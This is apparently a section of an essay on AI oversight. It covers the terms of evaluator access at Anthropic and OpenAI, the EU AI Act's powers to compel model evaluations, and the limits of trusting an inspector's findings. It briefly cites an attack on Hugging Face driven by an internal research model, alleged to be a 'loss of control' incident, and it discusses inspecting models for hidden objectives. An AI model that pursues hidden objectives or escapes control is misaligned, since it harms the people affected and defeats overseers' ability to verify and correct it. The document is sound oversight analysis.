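### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It aims for them to understand its systems as well as it does. That would be a large improvement for the public, but Anthropic's own understanding would limit theirs, and Anthropic doesn't know how often its inspections miss a hidden objective.

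The terms that the companies have agreed vary a great deal.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company computers, offices and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
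| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected alignment tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

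METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. The last exclusion hinders white-box inspection, because an inspector who doesn't know how a model is built can hardly trace how its activations produce an answer.

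*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, acknowledges that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff and decides on any request to see more. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see what the public can't. Transluce expects to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

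Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Under a further restriction, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction makes it harder for an employee to tell the public, through Apollo, something that management would prefer to keep quiet.

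METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can question saved copies of the model. Of OpenAI's four evaluators, only Goodfire is assigned to analyse models' internals. In Casper and colleagues' terms, these programmes therefore mostly offer outside-the-box access and very good black-box access.

Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.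 Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired him and two other safety staff by then, so he may have a grievance, but he also knows better than most what outside investigators need. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

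Independence is a problem at Anthropic too. One of its evaluators is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they evaluate. METR and Transluce avoid part of this problem by refusing payment from the companies, though they still need the companies' permission to evaluate them again.

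### Access that a company can't refuse

All these arrangements are voluntary, but since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model without its developer's consent. The Commission can do this to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, or when the documents a company has supplied aren't enough to judge whether it is complying with the Act. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

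The Act mentions access through programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. A programming interface normally gives black-box access, and source code shows how the software runs but not what the model has learned. Access to weights and activations would therefore have to come under "further appropriate technical means". The Commission could reasonably read the phrase that way, but a company would probably contest it.

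The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A research model that OpenAI never meant to sell was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the Commission probably could not have demanded access to it. Transluce's agreement similarly rules out publishing anything about internal-only models.

American authorities can use lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state has yet to prove these allegations. A court can order a company to hand over its records, which no evaluator working by agreement can do. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and lawyers looking for negligence ask different questions from inspectors looking for a hidden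 objective.

### Taking the developer's word

Someone with no access has to judge how likely an inspector's result is to apply to the system they are using. Suppose the imagined inspection from earlier cuts the risk of a hidden objective from 10% to 2.3%, but an outsider thinks there is a one in ten chance that the result is worthless to them, because the developer has changed the system, chosen what the inspectors saw or misreported what they found. The outsider's risk is then 0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 3.1%. Even a perfect inspection would leave them with a 1% risk, a hundred times the government's limit of 1 in 10,000.

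Better tools for reading activations can't reduce that 1%, which depends on whether the developer's staff are honest and competent and whether the evaluators are free to contradict them. Outsiders judge this as they would judge anyone, from past conduct, incentives and the testimony of others such as Korbak. Inspection can't make the AI more trustworthy to them than the people who vouch for it. Patients similarly rely on a medical board to vouch for surgeons, but the board doesn't need a surgeon's permission to investigate.

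Shulman's proposal avoids this by having each side inspect the system with its own experts. That is already possible for models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A government that ran Llama on its own computers could hash the file, examine every activation and control every instruction, and would not have to trust anyone else about which model it was using. It would still depend on Meta's account of how the model was trained.
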